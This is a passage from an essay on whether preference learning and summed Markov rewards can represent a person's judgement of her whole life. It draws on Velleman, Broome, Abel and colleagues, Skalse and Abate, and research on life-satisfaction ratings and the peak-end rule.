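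Choices between lotteries can show how much larger the career gap is than the pizza gap. Suppose Ruth would risk ending up with the partnership instead of midwifery to get the better pizza, but only if the risk was below 1 in 100,000. If she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the pizza gap is 1/100,000 of the career gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries over whole trajectories determine the value of each trajectory except for the unit and an added constant. Such choices determine the ratios between gaps, but Ruth and Miriam could accept and refuse the same lotteries even if they differed on how good their lives are.

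### Equal preferences and different aspirations

The economists Koen Decancq, Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert explain cases like the cousins' by distinguishing preferences from aspirations, the standards a person hopes or expects her life to meet. Two people may rank all possible lives identically and still differ in satisfaction because one has higher aspirations.

Suppose, for illustration, that a woman's satisfaction with a life is its value on the ranking the cousins share, minus the level she aspires to. Midwifery is worth 8, the partnership 7 and the present job 5. If Ruth aspires to 3, her satisfaction with the three lives is 5, 4 and 2. If Miriam aspires to 9, hers is −1, −2 and −4. Each woman's aspiration lowers all three of her figures equally, so it cancels out when she compares two lives.

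Now suppose Miriam becomes a midwife and Ruth keeps her present job. Miriam has the life that both women prefer, but her satisfaction is −1 and Ruth's is 2. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert conclude that satisfaction can be a misleading guide to who is better off, because it can contradict a ranking that both people share. Their argument is about well-being, but if the aim is to measure Miriam's own judgement of her life, her disappointment is part of that judgement, and a preference learner would miss it even if it recovered her preferences perfectly.

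### Where to put the zero

The neutral level is the point that separates lives good for a person from lives bad for her. The term is familiar from the philosopher John Broome's work on the value of lives. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, uses a zero of this kind to discuss how many people there should be. He scores the best lives we know at 100 and sets zero at the boundary where lives become worth living. He holds that it would have been better if a person below zero had not existed.

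Once the zero is fixed, ratios between lives' scores are meaningful. A life at 100 is a hundred times as good as a life at 1, and multiplying every score by ten preserves that ratio. Adding 100 to every score would change it, because the scores would become 200 and 101, making the better life just under twice as good. Kitcher argues that anyone who speaks of one life going vastly better than another needs a scale with a fixed zero. He also explicitly assumes that a single number can sum up the quality of a life and that different people's numbers are comparable.

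The comparison of fifty excellent years with an endless drab life also relied on a zero point, since the drab life's total could match that of the excellent years only because each drab day counted as +1. If 2 is subtracted from every day, an excellent day is still 99 better than a drab one, but each drab day is now worth −1, so the drab life's total never reaches that of the excellent years.

Engineers can add a zero point to preference learning by letting people reject all the options. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) do this with replies, and give rejecting them all a score of zero. Each reply's score is then the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over rejecting everything. If 60% choose a reply and 20% reject them all, the reply scores ln 3, or about 1.1. A negative score means that people would reject the reply more often than accept it.

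This matters in practice when a system writes several replies and sends the one with the highest score. Without a zero, it will send the least bad reply even when all of them are poor. In Rho and Lee's experiments, such failures more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, and a version that could hold back unacceptable replies reduced them by 70%. Rho and Lee also report that an earlier dataset labelled pairs in which neither reply was valid, but its makers removed those pairs before training.

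Rho and Lee's zero depends on the prompt, because people tolerate more in a creative reply than in a factual one. Wang and colleagues likewise measure each reply against a reference chosen for its prompt. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal to answer, and for helpfulness it is a score that only about 15% of the model's own replies would beat. These are sensible standards for replies, but lives have no obvious equivalent. If Ruth rejected both midwifery and the partnership, she would stay in her present job. That job would then be the zero, and it may be well above or below the neutral level.

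### Trading years and taking gambles

Health economists can use length of life to fix a zero. In a time trade-off, a person compares ten years in some state of health with a shorter period in full health, which the researcher shortens until the person finds the two equally good. Being dead counts as 0 and a year in full health counts as 1, so if the person settles on seven years, a year in that state is worth 7/10, or 0.7.

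Adding a constant to the value of every year changes this comparison, unlike an ordinary one. The ten years were worth 10 × 0.7 = 7 and the seven healthy years 7 × 1 = 7. If each year gains 1, the totals become 17 and 14, so the two periods are no longer equal. Skalse and colleagues obtain a similar result for rewards that add up over time. Noisy comparisons between stretches of every length determine all the rewards except those for events that cannot happen, because people can in effect compare a stretch with nothing.

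The calculation assumes that ten equal years are worth ten times as much as one. A parent might also refuse to give up any years because her children need her, however bad her health is. The calculation's zero is the point at which living longer stops being worthwhile, which differs from the neutral level for a whole life. Miriam could think that her life so far has been bad for her and still want the next ten years very much.

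A standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The researcher offers a person a certain state or a gamble between a better state and a worse one, and varies the odds until she has no preference. If p is the chance of the worse state at that point, then:

value of the certain state = p × value of the worse state + (1 − p) × value of the better state

If death is set at 0 and the best state at 1, a person who would give up a guaranteed state for a gamble on the best state, with a risk of death of up to 10%, values the guaranteed state at 0.9.

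Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, applied the method to life satisfaction. They recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom and analysed 297 responses. Participants read descriptions of the careers, relationships and physical fitness of five imaginary people, and rated each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants also chose, in an imagined medical setting, between having one of these lives for certain and gambling on a better one at the risk of a worse one or of death. The risk started at one in two and fell in stages, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

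The typical participant refused a gamble between neighbouring lives when the risk of getting the worse one was one in two, and accepted it when the risk was one in five. Cooper and colleagues put the point of indifference at a risk of about 32%, which makes a step down count for about 2.2 times as much as a step up. Yet the median life satisfaction ratings are evenly spaced, two points apart. Equal differences in life satisfaction therefore need not be equal differences in value, even to the person who gave the ratings.

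This conclusion depends on how people handle risk. Psychologists have found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. On one extrapolation that Cooper and colleagues tested, people treat a one-in-a-million risk as if it were about 2,000 times larger. The values were still curved after the researchers allowed for this, but less so.

The position of death on the scale is even less certain. In an earlier time trade-off study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues, participants treated death as equivalent to a life satisfaction of about 2 out of 10, but Cooper and colleagues' participants strongly avoided risking death even when the alternative was a life rated 2. Cooper and colleagues had set death at zero and offered no life worse than that, so their study could not have found that people considered any life worse than death. Some participants left gambles unfinished, for reasons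 that included a lack of context and discomfort with choices about death.

### Asking for a number

A researcher could avoid these trades by asking Ruth directly how good her life is. A rating gives a level, which comparisons cannot, so it would distinguish her from Miriam. Comparisons may be easier to give, but that is little advantage if they don't show how good her life is.

Ratings are hard to interpret because people use scales differently. Ruth may keep 10 for a perfect life and rate her own very good life 7, while Miriam, who thinks equally well of her own life, rates it 9. Cooper and colleagues used their five imaginary people partly to detect such differences. If Ruth rates one of them 6 and Miriam rates the same person 8, Ruth's 6 may mean the same as Miriam's 8, and a researcher can adjust their ratings of their own lives to account for this.

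The adjustment works only if the two women judge the imaginary person by the same standard and differ just in the numbers they give. If Miriam's aspirations made her harsher about everyone's life, including the imaginary one, the adjustment would treat part of her real dissatisfaction as a habit of using low numbers. Cooper and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking participants to take each character's point of view. About 5% of participants still ranked some of the lives in an unexpected order. In the pilot, people who did so said they needed challenge rather than a "perfect life". The researchers discarded such answers as misunderstandings of life satisfaction, although preferring a harder life may be a considered view of what makes a life good.

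A rating scale does not mark the neutral level either. Some policy analysts multiply each year of life by its satisfaction rating to get a total in "wellbeing-adjusted life years". A year rated 1 then adds 1 to the total. If Peasgood's participants were right to place death at about 2, it should lower the total instead. A researcher could ask people which rating separates a good life from a bad one, but she would have to ask each of them, and each person would still be answering on a scale of their own making.

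### Which decisions need a zero

A defender of preference learning can correctly reply that an assistant helping Ruth choose between two careers needs no zero point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves a version of this for language models. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, training on either produces the same best model. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most kinds of data when the aim is to find the best course of action in a fixed environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which do not show how large a risk is worth taking.

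The missing zero matters when a decision is more than a choice from a fixed list. An assistant that has found Ruth five possible jobs may have to decide whether any is good enough or whether to keep looking. A doctor and patient considering a treatment that would add two years in poor health need to know whether those years would be good for the patient. Answering Kitcher's question about how many people there should be requires a neutral level for lives that have not begun. And if a counsellor wants to give her one free appointment to whichever cousin is worse off, she needs to know how good each woman's life is on a common scale.

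Adding an option, such as continuing the search or declining the treatment, can turn some of these decisions into comparisons. Someone must then collect those comparisons, since a record of choices between jobs will not contain them. It is harder to learn in this way whether a person judges their whole life to have been good. Ruth can choose how to spend her remaining years, but she cannot choose never to have lived, so an assistant would have to ask her to find out whether she is glad of her life so far.

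## Can a sum of moment-by-moment rewards express the value of a whole life?

Suppose Ruth gave her assistant a number for how well each period of her life had gone. The assistant would still need a rule for combining them into a judgement of her whole life, and the usual rule in reinforcement learning is to add them up. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that the value of a life is not in general such a sum.

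Velleman describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves until it ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into a miserable old age. Both contain the same total of momentary well-being (how well off a person is at a particular time). Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. His argument requires only that this preference be reasonable, not that it be correct, because if a life's value were simply the total, the two lives would be equally good.

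He gives no numbers, but suppose each life has four periods, worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the improving life and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the declining one. Each total is 20. In reinforcement learning these numbers would be rewards. Most systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action and not on what came before. The system tries to maximise the return, a sum in which a reward counts for less the later it comes:

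return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. If it is 0.9, the returns are:

improving life: 2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 8 ≈ 16.3

declining life: 8 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 2 ≈ 18.1

Standard discounting therefore favours the life that most people would reject, if Velleman is right. Designers typically choose a discount factor of at least 0.9 (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*), but even a slight discount compounds over a long life. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a day one year away counts for about 2.6% as much as today. A designer could set the factor to 1, since a life ends and its total is finite, but the two lives would then tie at 20.

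### Giving later years more weight

A Markov reward can favour the improving life if the state includes the person's age. If the designer multiplies the rewards for the four periods by 1, 2, 3 and 4, without discounting, the improving life scores 60 and the declining life scores 40.

The philosopher Michael Slote compares a politician who gains office late in life, after years without power, with one who has the same success when young, then loses power and never regains it. Most people would call the one who succeeds late more fortunate, and Slote concludes that what happens late in life naturally has more weight.

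Velleman agrees about the politicians but not about the reason. He suspects that a politician who was told only that he would have ten successful years would not mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would start to care if he learned that the late success would complete a slow rise and the early one would come before a sudden fall. Weighting also implies that enough early happiness can always make up for a bad ending. In the example above, raising the first period of the declining life from 8 to 30 would bring its score to 62 and make it the better life. But Velleman thinks that some turns in a life may be so bad that no amount of earlier happiness makes up for them.

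In Velleman's view, the value of a life depends on how its events are related, and later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. The politician's years of toil might end with an election victory, or with a lottery win that lets him retire young. He could be equally well off at every moment in both versions, but the victory would make his struggles worthwhile, while the lottery win would make them unnecessary. Velleman concludes that the value of a life can't be calculated from amounts of momentary well-being, even if the calculation accounts for their order.

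Velleman makes the same point about marriage. In one life, ten unhappy years end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, the first marriage becomes happy after ten equally bad years, and the person comes to see those years as its foundation. Velleman prefers the life in which the first marriage recovers, even if both lives fulfil her desires equally. Because the person who divorces never gets the happy first marriage she wanted, he supposes that in both lives she also wished just as strongly to start again with someone else, but did nothing about it during those ten years. Each ending then fulfils one of these desires and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which her efforts succeed.

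### Rankings that no Markov reward can produce

Velleman's examples do not settle what a reward function can express. A Markov reward can score winning an election above winning the lottery, because these are different events. But it can make the election worth more to someone who worked for it for years only if the current state records that work.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning system through rewards. The task can take one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. A partial ordering ranks some items above others and may leave the rest unranked. A person's judgements about whole lives are most like an ordering of trajectories. For each form, Abel and colleagues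 proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action exactly once. In Ruth's terms, suppose she has two decades of work ahead of her and can spend each in a secure job or an adventurous one. She wants one decade of each, in either order, and thinks two decades of the same kind would be worse. The state shows only which decade it is. A Markov reward must then give one number to each kind of job in each decade:

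| Life | Return without discounting |
|---|---|
| Secure, then adventurous | S₁ + A₂ |
| Adventurous, then secure | A₁ + S₂ |
| Secure, then secure | S₁ + S₂ |
| Adventurous, then adventurous | A₁ + A₂ |

The returns of the two mixed lives add up to S₁ + S₂ + A₁ + A₂, and so do the returns of the two unmixed lives. Both mixed lives can't score higher than both unmixed lives, because their combined total would then have to be larger. Raising A₂ increases the return of the life that goes from security to adventure, but it increases the return of the life of constant adventure by just as much. Discounting multiplies S₂ and A₂ by the same factor, so the two totals stay equal.

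Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, if the designer can fully describe the environment and the task.

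The result depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. If Alice only wants one particular policy to score highest, Skalse and Abate show that some Markov reward can achieve this, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. They consider this test too weak because a system in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This is a reasonable demand for an assistant helping Ruth, because the best life she can imagine may not be available and she needs help choosing among those that are.

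### Balance, risk and the freedom to do otherwise

People often care about several things that do not simply add together. Suppose Ruth judges a life by the weaker of its two sides, work and friendship. Three possible lives score 10 and 2, 2 and 10, and 5 and 5 on these sides. She ranks the balanced life first because its weaker side scores 5, while the weaker side of each of the others scores 2. Adding the scores with equal weights gives totals of 12, 12 and 10, so the balanced life comes last. With any other positive weights, at least one of the lopsided lives still beats it, because their totals average 1.2 times the balanced life's total.

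Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If any Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining several objectives, then a weighted sum of those objectives also produces that ranking. Markov rewards therefore cannot express a rule based on the weakest side of a life, except in special cases such as when the same side is always the weakest. They also generally cannot express a rule that puts one aim strictly before another, or a rule of pursuing friendship only after work has reached an acceptable level.

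Attitudes to risk are another difficulty. If one policy reliably earns 5 and another earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, an ordinary system chooses the gamble because its average is 5.5. Economists often represent a cautious person by applying a function that flattens as the amount grows, such as the square root. Under the square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

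No Markov reward can make this adjustment in general. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in their unit and an added constant, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. So one return cannot be the square root of another. This is because a Markov reward ignores how much the agent has already gained, which may affect whether a gamble is worth taking. Ruth's choices between lotteries could show that she values whole lives in this way, but a learner that assumed a Markov reward could not represent those values accurately.

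People may also care about what they could have done. Ruth might think better of a career in law if she chose it with the midwifery place open to her than if she had no alternative, even if every working day were the same. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, and give the example of requiring a machine to always be able to return to where it started. A designer who knows the environment can work out an ordinary reward that has the same effect there, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

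### Letting the reward depend on history

The usual fix is to let each reward depend on what has happened so far. For Ruth's two decades, the designer could give no reward in the first decade and a reward of 1 in the second if her job differs from her earlier one. Both mixed lives then score 1 and both unmixed lives score 0. Standard algorithms require a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, so the designer also adds Ruth's first job to the state.

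The same method can favour improvement. Suppose the reward for each period is its well-being plus half the change since the period before:

improving life: 2 + (4 + 1) + (6 + 1) + (8 + 1) = 23

declining life: 8 + (6 − 1) + (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 17

Velleman would object that this formula still uses only ordered amounts. But a history can contain events as well as amounts, so a reward can depend on whether a politician benefited from winning office after working for it or from buying a lottery ticket.

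An engineer could also score the whole trajectory directly. Any consistent ranking of a finite number of lives can be represented by scores. To turn those scores into rewards, she can score the life up to each point and make each reward the change in score since the previous point. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the score of the whole life. A sum can therefore express even Velleman's judgements if each reward can depend on what happened earlier in the life.

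But the rewards in the sum no longer measure how well off the person was at each moment. When the politician wins, his reward must include the value his victory gives to his earlier struggles. Velleman denies that the victory makes the politician better off during those struggles, and he has no reason to think the politician is better off on election night by the full amount of the reward.

In *The value of living longer*, Broome discusses a similar move, which he calls dispersing value. A theorist who knows the value of a whole can always divide it into parts and assign one part to each time. Broome argues that an arbitrary division does not help anyone find the value of the whole, because the theorist had to know it first. The parts are useful only if each is a genuine value that one could assess separately. Likewise, history-dependent rewards can store Ruth's judgement in a form that a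 reinforcement learner can use, but someone must first find out what her judgement is.

The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the length of a life. If each of eighty years could be one of two kinds, a reward that depended only on the year and its kind would need 160 numbers, while a separate score for every possible life would need 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 million billion billion. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that completely general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A practical method has to assume that some short summary of the past is enough to determine the reward.

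### Learning from scores for whole trajectories

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, by Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), describes a way to learn such a summary. Each training example is a trajectory with one score for the whole and none for the individual steps. A neural network goes through the trajectory step by step, carrying forward a few numbers called a hidden state. At each step it updates the hidden state and predicts a reward from it and what is happening now. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards add up to roughly the trajectory's score.

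Early and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earned a reward for reaching treasure only if it had collected a key first, but the state recorded only its position. In others, the value of the treasure depended on the time or on how long the agent had spent charging. In the hardest, a lunar lander had to stay on its landing pad for fifty steps before taking off again to hover.

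On the key task, a model that assumed Markov rewards predicted the total score with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the design that performed best on average across the tasks. Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the hidden state. With this design, the agents came close to those trained with the true rewards and the true hidden information, and did better on two tasks. To test how well the method tolerated mistakes, the researchers swapped scores between trajectories in all the tasks except the lunar lander. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the design did as badly as the Markov model did with perfect labels.

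These experiments show that a learner can recover a simple dependence on history from overall scores. However, programs, not people, supplied the scores, and the researchers knew in advance that a hidden state of two numbers was enough. The trajectories lasted at most 500 steps. It is unclear how large a hidden state Ruth's judgement of her life would need, or how many scored lives a learner would need to learn it.

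If people provide the scores, the hidden state could capture distortions in their judgement as well as their reasons. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule, people's tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Training a network only to predict scores would not teach it to treat this tendency differently from a considered view that endings matter.

A chatbot's reward model already scores a complete reply as a whole, so a sentence's effect on the score can depend on the sentences before it. But the two minutes Ruth might take to read a reply are only about one part in 21 million of an eighty-year life.

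### The case for adding up

A designer needs none of this if the value of a life really is the sum of its moments. Defenders of that view can say that people who prefer the improving life have not accepted that the totals are equal. These people may be assuming that successes and miseries are more intense in maturity than in childhood, which would give the improving life more momentary good. Velleman doubts this because he thinks that people, if asked for their reasons, would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, and would not mention the intensity of old age.

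That reply is less effective against a different version of the objection. An old man whose life has declined probably remembers what he has lost, and a woman whose life is improving has hope. If these feelings affect their well-being, the numbers for each period already include them. A reader who considers them again when comparing the lives counts them twice, and might well say she is responding to the trend. The same could be true of the politician's pride in a victory he has earned. Velleman can stipulate that the moments are equal, but it is hard to be sure that anyone judges the lives on that assumption.

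Velleman also argues that adding up gives childhood too much influence over a life's total value. Halfway through, the declining life has accumulated 14 and the improving life 6. If no period can be worth less than 0 or more than 10, the declining life cannot end below 14 and the improving life cannot end above 26. Velleman says nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and concludes that they have set such limits. But a defender of the sum can accept these limits. A happy childhood was good while it lasted, and it is not obviously absurd to say that later misfortunes cannot cancel that good.

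Broome is more sympathetic to the sum. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Weighing Lives* treats lifetime well-being as the sum of a person's well-being at every time, with zero at the level where living on is neither better nor worse. He is more cautious in his later lecture *How to value a person's life* (2022), where he lists other possibilities, such as giving special importance to the end of a life, to a high peak or to an even course. He admits that he knows few theoretical arguments for choosing among them, and proposes adding up as the default until someone gives a good reason to depart from it. Health economists already do something similar when they add up quality-adjusted years of life.

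Broome does reject a different assumption about moments, which he calls the separability of times. It holds that one can value how everyone is faring at each time without considering other times, and that these values together determine the value of the whole. He imagines two countries in which exactly two people are alive at any time, always at the same level of well-being, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. The countries are equally good at every moment, so separability implies that they are equally good overall, but Broome thinks the one with longer lives is better. His example is a problem for a system that adds up momentary well-being across all its users, because such a system would be indifferent between keeping Ruth alive and replacing her with a new person who was just as well off. It does not refute adding up within a single life, since a life twice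 as long at the same level has twice the total.

Even someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can deny that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments. In *Whole-Life Welfarism*, Bramble (2014) distinguishes momentary well-being from lifetime well-being, and argues that something can raise one without raising the other. One more short, mild headache makes a person worse off while it lasts, but may not make her life as a whole any worse. He compares the pleasure in a life to the colour in a painting. Extending a painting in the same one or two drab colours does not make it more colourful, and repeating an identical pleasure may not make a life more pleasant overall. On his view, what matters is the variety of pleasures and how good each is the first time.

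On this view, the endless drab life in Parfit's case against the summative theory would stop gaining value once its small pleasures began to repeat. A reward function could follow Bramble's rule only by keeping track of which pleasures the person had already had. The rule is awkward for pain, because Bramble allows that many headaches can make a life worse. He must then accept that at some point one more headache does matter, though he leaves the question of when to the theory of lifetime well-being.

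### Which limits belong to preference learning

The impossibility results apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Preference learning does not require such rewards, because a Bradley-Terry model can score whole lives. If Ruth ranks lives consistently, and their descriptions include everything her ranking depends on, then some set of scores matches her ranking, even if she cares about improvement, balance or efforts that pay off.

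Both conditions matter. Adding history to the model does not help if her preferences are circular. If she cares about alternatives she never took up, the history must also include the offers she declined, not just what happened.

A learner can also fail because of how engineers divide up its data. Suppose they ask Ruth to compare a secure decade with an adventurous one, first for her thirties and then for her forties, without mentioning the other decade. She might have no preference either time. Even a model with unlimited memory would learn from these answers that all four combinations were equally good, although she clearly prefers lives with one decade of each kind. The engineers would have to show her both decades together to discover this. But there are soon too many combinations for anyone to compare, so every learner must assume that her judgement follows some simpler pattern, and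 a plain sum is one of the simplest.

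## Do people have a settled judgement of their lives for a system to learn?

A learner can fit a pattern to Ruth's judgement of her life only if she has such a judgement. Some psychologists think that people usually have none until a researcher asks. Schwarz and Strack (1988), in *Evaluating one's life*, point out that people often spend less than a minute on a survey question, far too little time to review a whole life. They search their memories only until they can answer with reasonable confidence. The first things they remember are usually ones they have thought about often or recently, so their answer can depend on what happened just before the question.

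### Judgements made on the spot

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on question order, which Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) reported in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* and published a year later as *Priming and communication*. In one, 180 students at the University of Illinois rated how happy they were with life in general, from 1 to 11, and wrote how many times a month they went on a date. The two answers were practically unrelated when the general question came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first.

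A third group also answered the dating question first, but a sentence introduced the two questions together as being about areas that may matter for people's well-being. The correlation in this group was only 0.15. Strack and colleagues attribute the drop to the conversational rule that people avoid repeating what they have just said. If a friend asks Ruth how her sister is and then how her family is, she will probably leave her sister out of the second answer. Students who saw the questions as a pair apparently left dating out of their second answer in the same way.

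Average happiness did not differ significantly between the groups, but the order of the questions changed which students gave high ratings. A researcher using these answers to estimate how much weight students give to dating would have inferred almost none from one questionnaire and a great deal from the other.

Memories can also push a rating in either direction. People who had just written down three good events from their recent lives rated their lives higher than people who had written down three bad ones (8.9 against 7.1 on an 11-point scale). When the events were at least five years old, people who recalled good ones gave lower ratings than people who recalled bad ones (7.5 against 8.5). People seem to have treated recent events as part of their present lives and compared their present lives with the old ones.

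On this account, mood also affects how people judge their lives. Schwarz and Strack describe telephone interviews in which people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, by about 2 points on a 10-point scale. The gap almost vanished when the interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, first asked about the weather. Once people could blame the rain for their mood, they apparently stopped treating the mood as evidence about their lives.

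*Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), a later chapter by the same psychologists, concludes that such reports do not reflect a stable inner state. It also reports that when people answer the same question twice in a one-hour interview, the correlation between their answers is no higher than 0.60. If so, the 6 that Ruth gave her life on the ladder may partly reflect what she had been talking about.

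### How stable the ratings are

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi did a meta-analysis of question-order studies in 2005. Schimmack reports on his blog, Replication Index, that earlier questions had only a small effect and that the pattern varied between studies. He is a party to the dispute, but *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* reports a similar result. People rated their lives more than once in a single interview, and the topics they discussed in between had only small effects on the final rating.

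Schwarz and Strack had also reported an experiment in which people answered questions about their marriage and their general life satisfaction. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, ran a version of this one with more than 7,000 people. The correlation was 0.44 with the general question first and 0.38 with the relationship question first, a small difference in the opposite direction. Nine later experiments on mood, with 118 to 401 participants each, mostly found no significant effect on people's ratings of their lives, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than the original ones.

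Question order may still matter for some people. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures* that Americans gave more weight than Japanese participants to the best areas of their lives, particularly when they had rated those areas first. The Japanese participants tended to give more weight to the worst areas.

Ratings are also fairly stable over long periods. Schimmack and Oishi found that ratings a year apart correlated at about 0.50 for single questions and up to 0.70 for scales with several items. Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, gave the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale to 4,999 adults in Leipzig twice, about six years apart. The totals correlated at 0.66, and the individual statements at 0.52 to 0.56. The totals correlated more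 strongly because chance errors partly cancel when several answers are added together. The ratings also changed as one would expect of a real judgement. For instance, people who became less anxious over the six years tended to become more satisfied.

Schwarz and Strack's claim that people construct the judgement when asked is compatible with this stability. Ruth could work out her answer again each time and still reach nearly the same one, because she would be thinking about the same job, friendships and disappointments. Schwarz and Strack expect someone going through a divorce to take it into account whether or not an earlier question mentions marriage. The two sides disagree about how much of the answer comes from lasting concerns rather than the last few minutes, and the larger studies suggest that lasting concerns matter more. Whether Ruth remembers her judgement or rebuilds it matters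 little to a system learning it, provided she would rebuild it in much the same way next month.

However, a stable rating need not be a judgement of one's life. Some people may rate everything favourably, from their marriages to their local bus service. The Replication Index discusses this explanation of stability, called halo bias, as one that would make the ratings invalid. A model could then predict Ruth's ratings well for years but have learned mainly about her temperament.

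### Painful episodes and happy lives

People also have to judge their past from memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the temperature rose to about 15 °C. Most felt less pain during the extra 30 seconds, but it was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two (69%) chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

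This result fits the peak-end rule if people roughly average the peak and the end. In an earlier experiment, people saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series contains more total discomfort, 19 against 15, but its peak and end average 6, compared with 8 for the first. How long an experience lasts has surprisingly little effect on how people judge it afterwards, which psychologists call duration neglect. Among patients whose colonoscopies had taken between 4 and 69 minutes, the length of the procedure made no significant difference to how bad they remembered it being.

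A learner that added up the discomfort of each moment would rank the shorter cold-water trial above the longer one. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) think it should, because the rule that extra moments of misery make an experience worse has "the force of a logical principle". A learner fitted to the students' choices would break this rule and recommend the longer trial.

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found the same pattern in judgements of whole lives in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001). Participants read about an imaginary woman who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest. These extra years lowered participants' ratings of how desirable her life was and how much total happiness it contained. Whether she lived for about thirty years or about sixty made little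 difference to the ratings. When the life was miserable, adding five years that were bad, but less bad than the rest, raised the ratings.

### Mistakes or values

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense". Most wrongly remembered the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, although on average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer. The researchers doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would turn it down to keep his hand in slowly warming water.

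The case is less clear when the memory itself matters. A doctor might be able to make a patient remember a painful procedure as less bad by adding a few minutes of milder pain. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this from a description, but that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. People usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description, but here the experienced patients would be relying on a distorted memory. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the question of which preference should count has a straightforward answer. Broome's *More pain or less?* (1996) discusses the doctor's problem, which is that producing a more favourable judgement means causing more pain.

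Ratings of whole lives can reflect both mistakes and values. Participants who thought that the five pleasant years reduced the woman's total happiness were wrong, because adding a positive amount to a total cannot make it smaller. But those who found the longer life less desirable were not necessarily mistaken. They may have thought that a life is better if it ends at its best point, which is compatible with Velleman's view that the order of events matters. Bramble could add that five years of milder pleasures contribute little to a life that already contains greater ones.

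Even so, few people would advise the woman at thirty to refuse five more pleasant years. That would be like refusing the towel, except that she would lose something good instead of suffering something bad. A person could think the shorter life is better as a whole and still want the extra years when the time comes, without contradicting herself, because she is answering a different question each time. If Ruth's assistant learned only from ratings of complete lives, it might steer her away from a quiet retirement she would be glad to have.

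The assistant could test whether Ruth's judgement was a slip or part of what she values by showing her what it implies. If she rated the longer life lower but changed her mind on seeing that it was the same life with five pleasant years added, the first rating was probably a slip. If she stood by it and gave a reason, the assistant would have reason to treat it as part of what she values. If the assistant corrected every departure from the sum, it would impose a theory of well-being on her that she may reject.

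### Whether there is an attitude to learn

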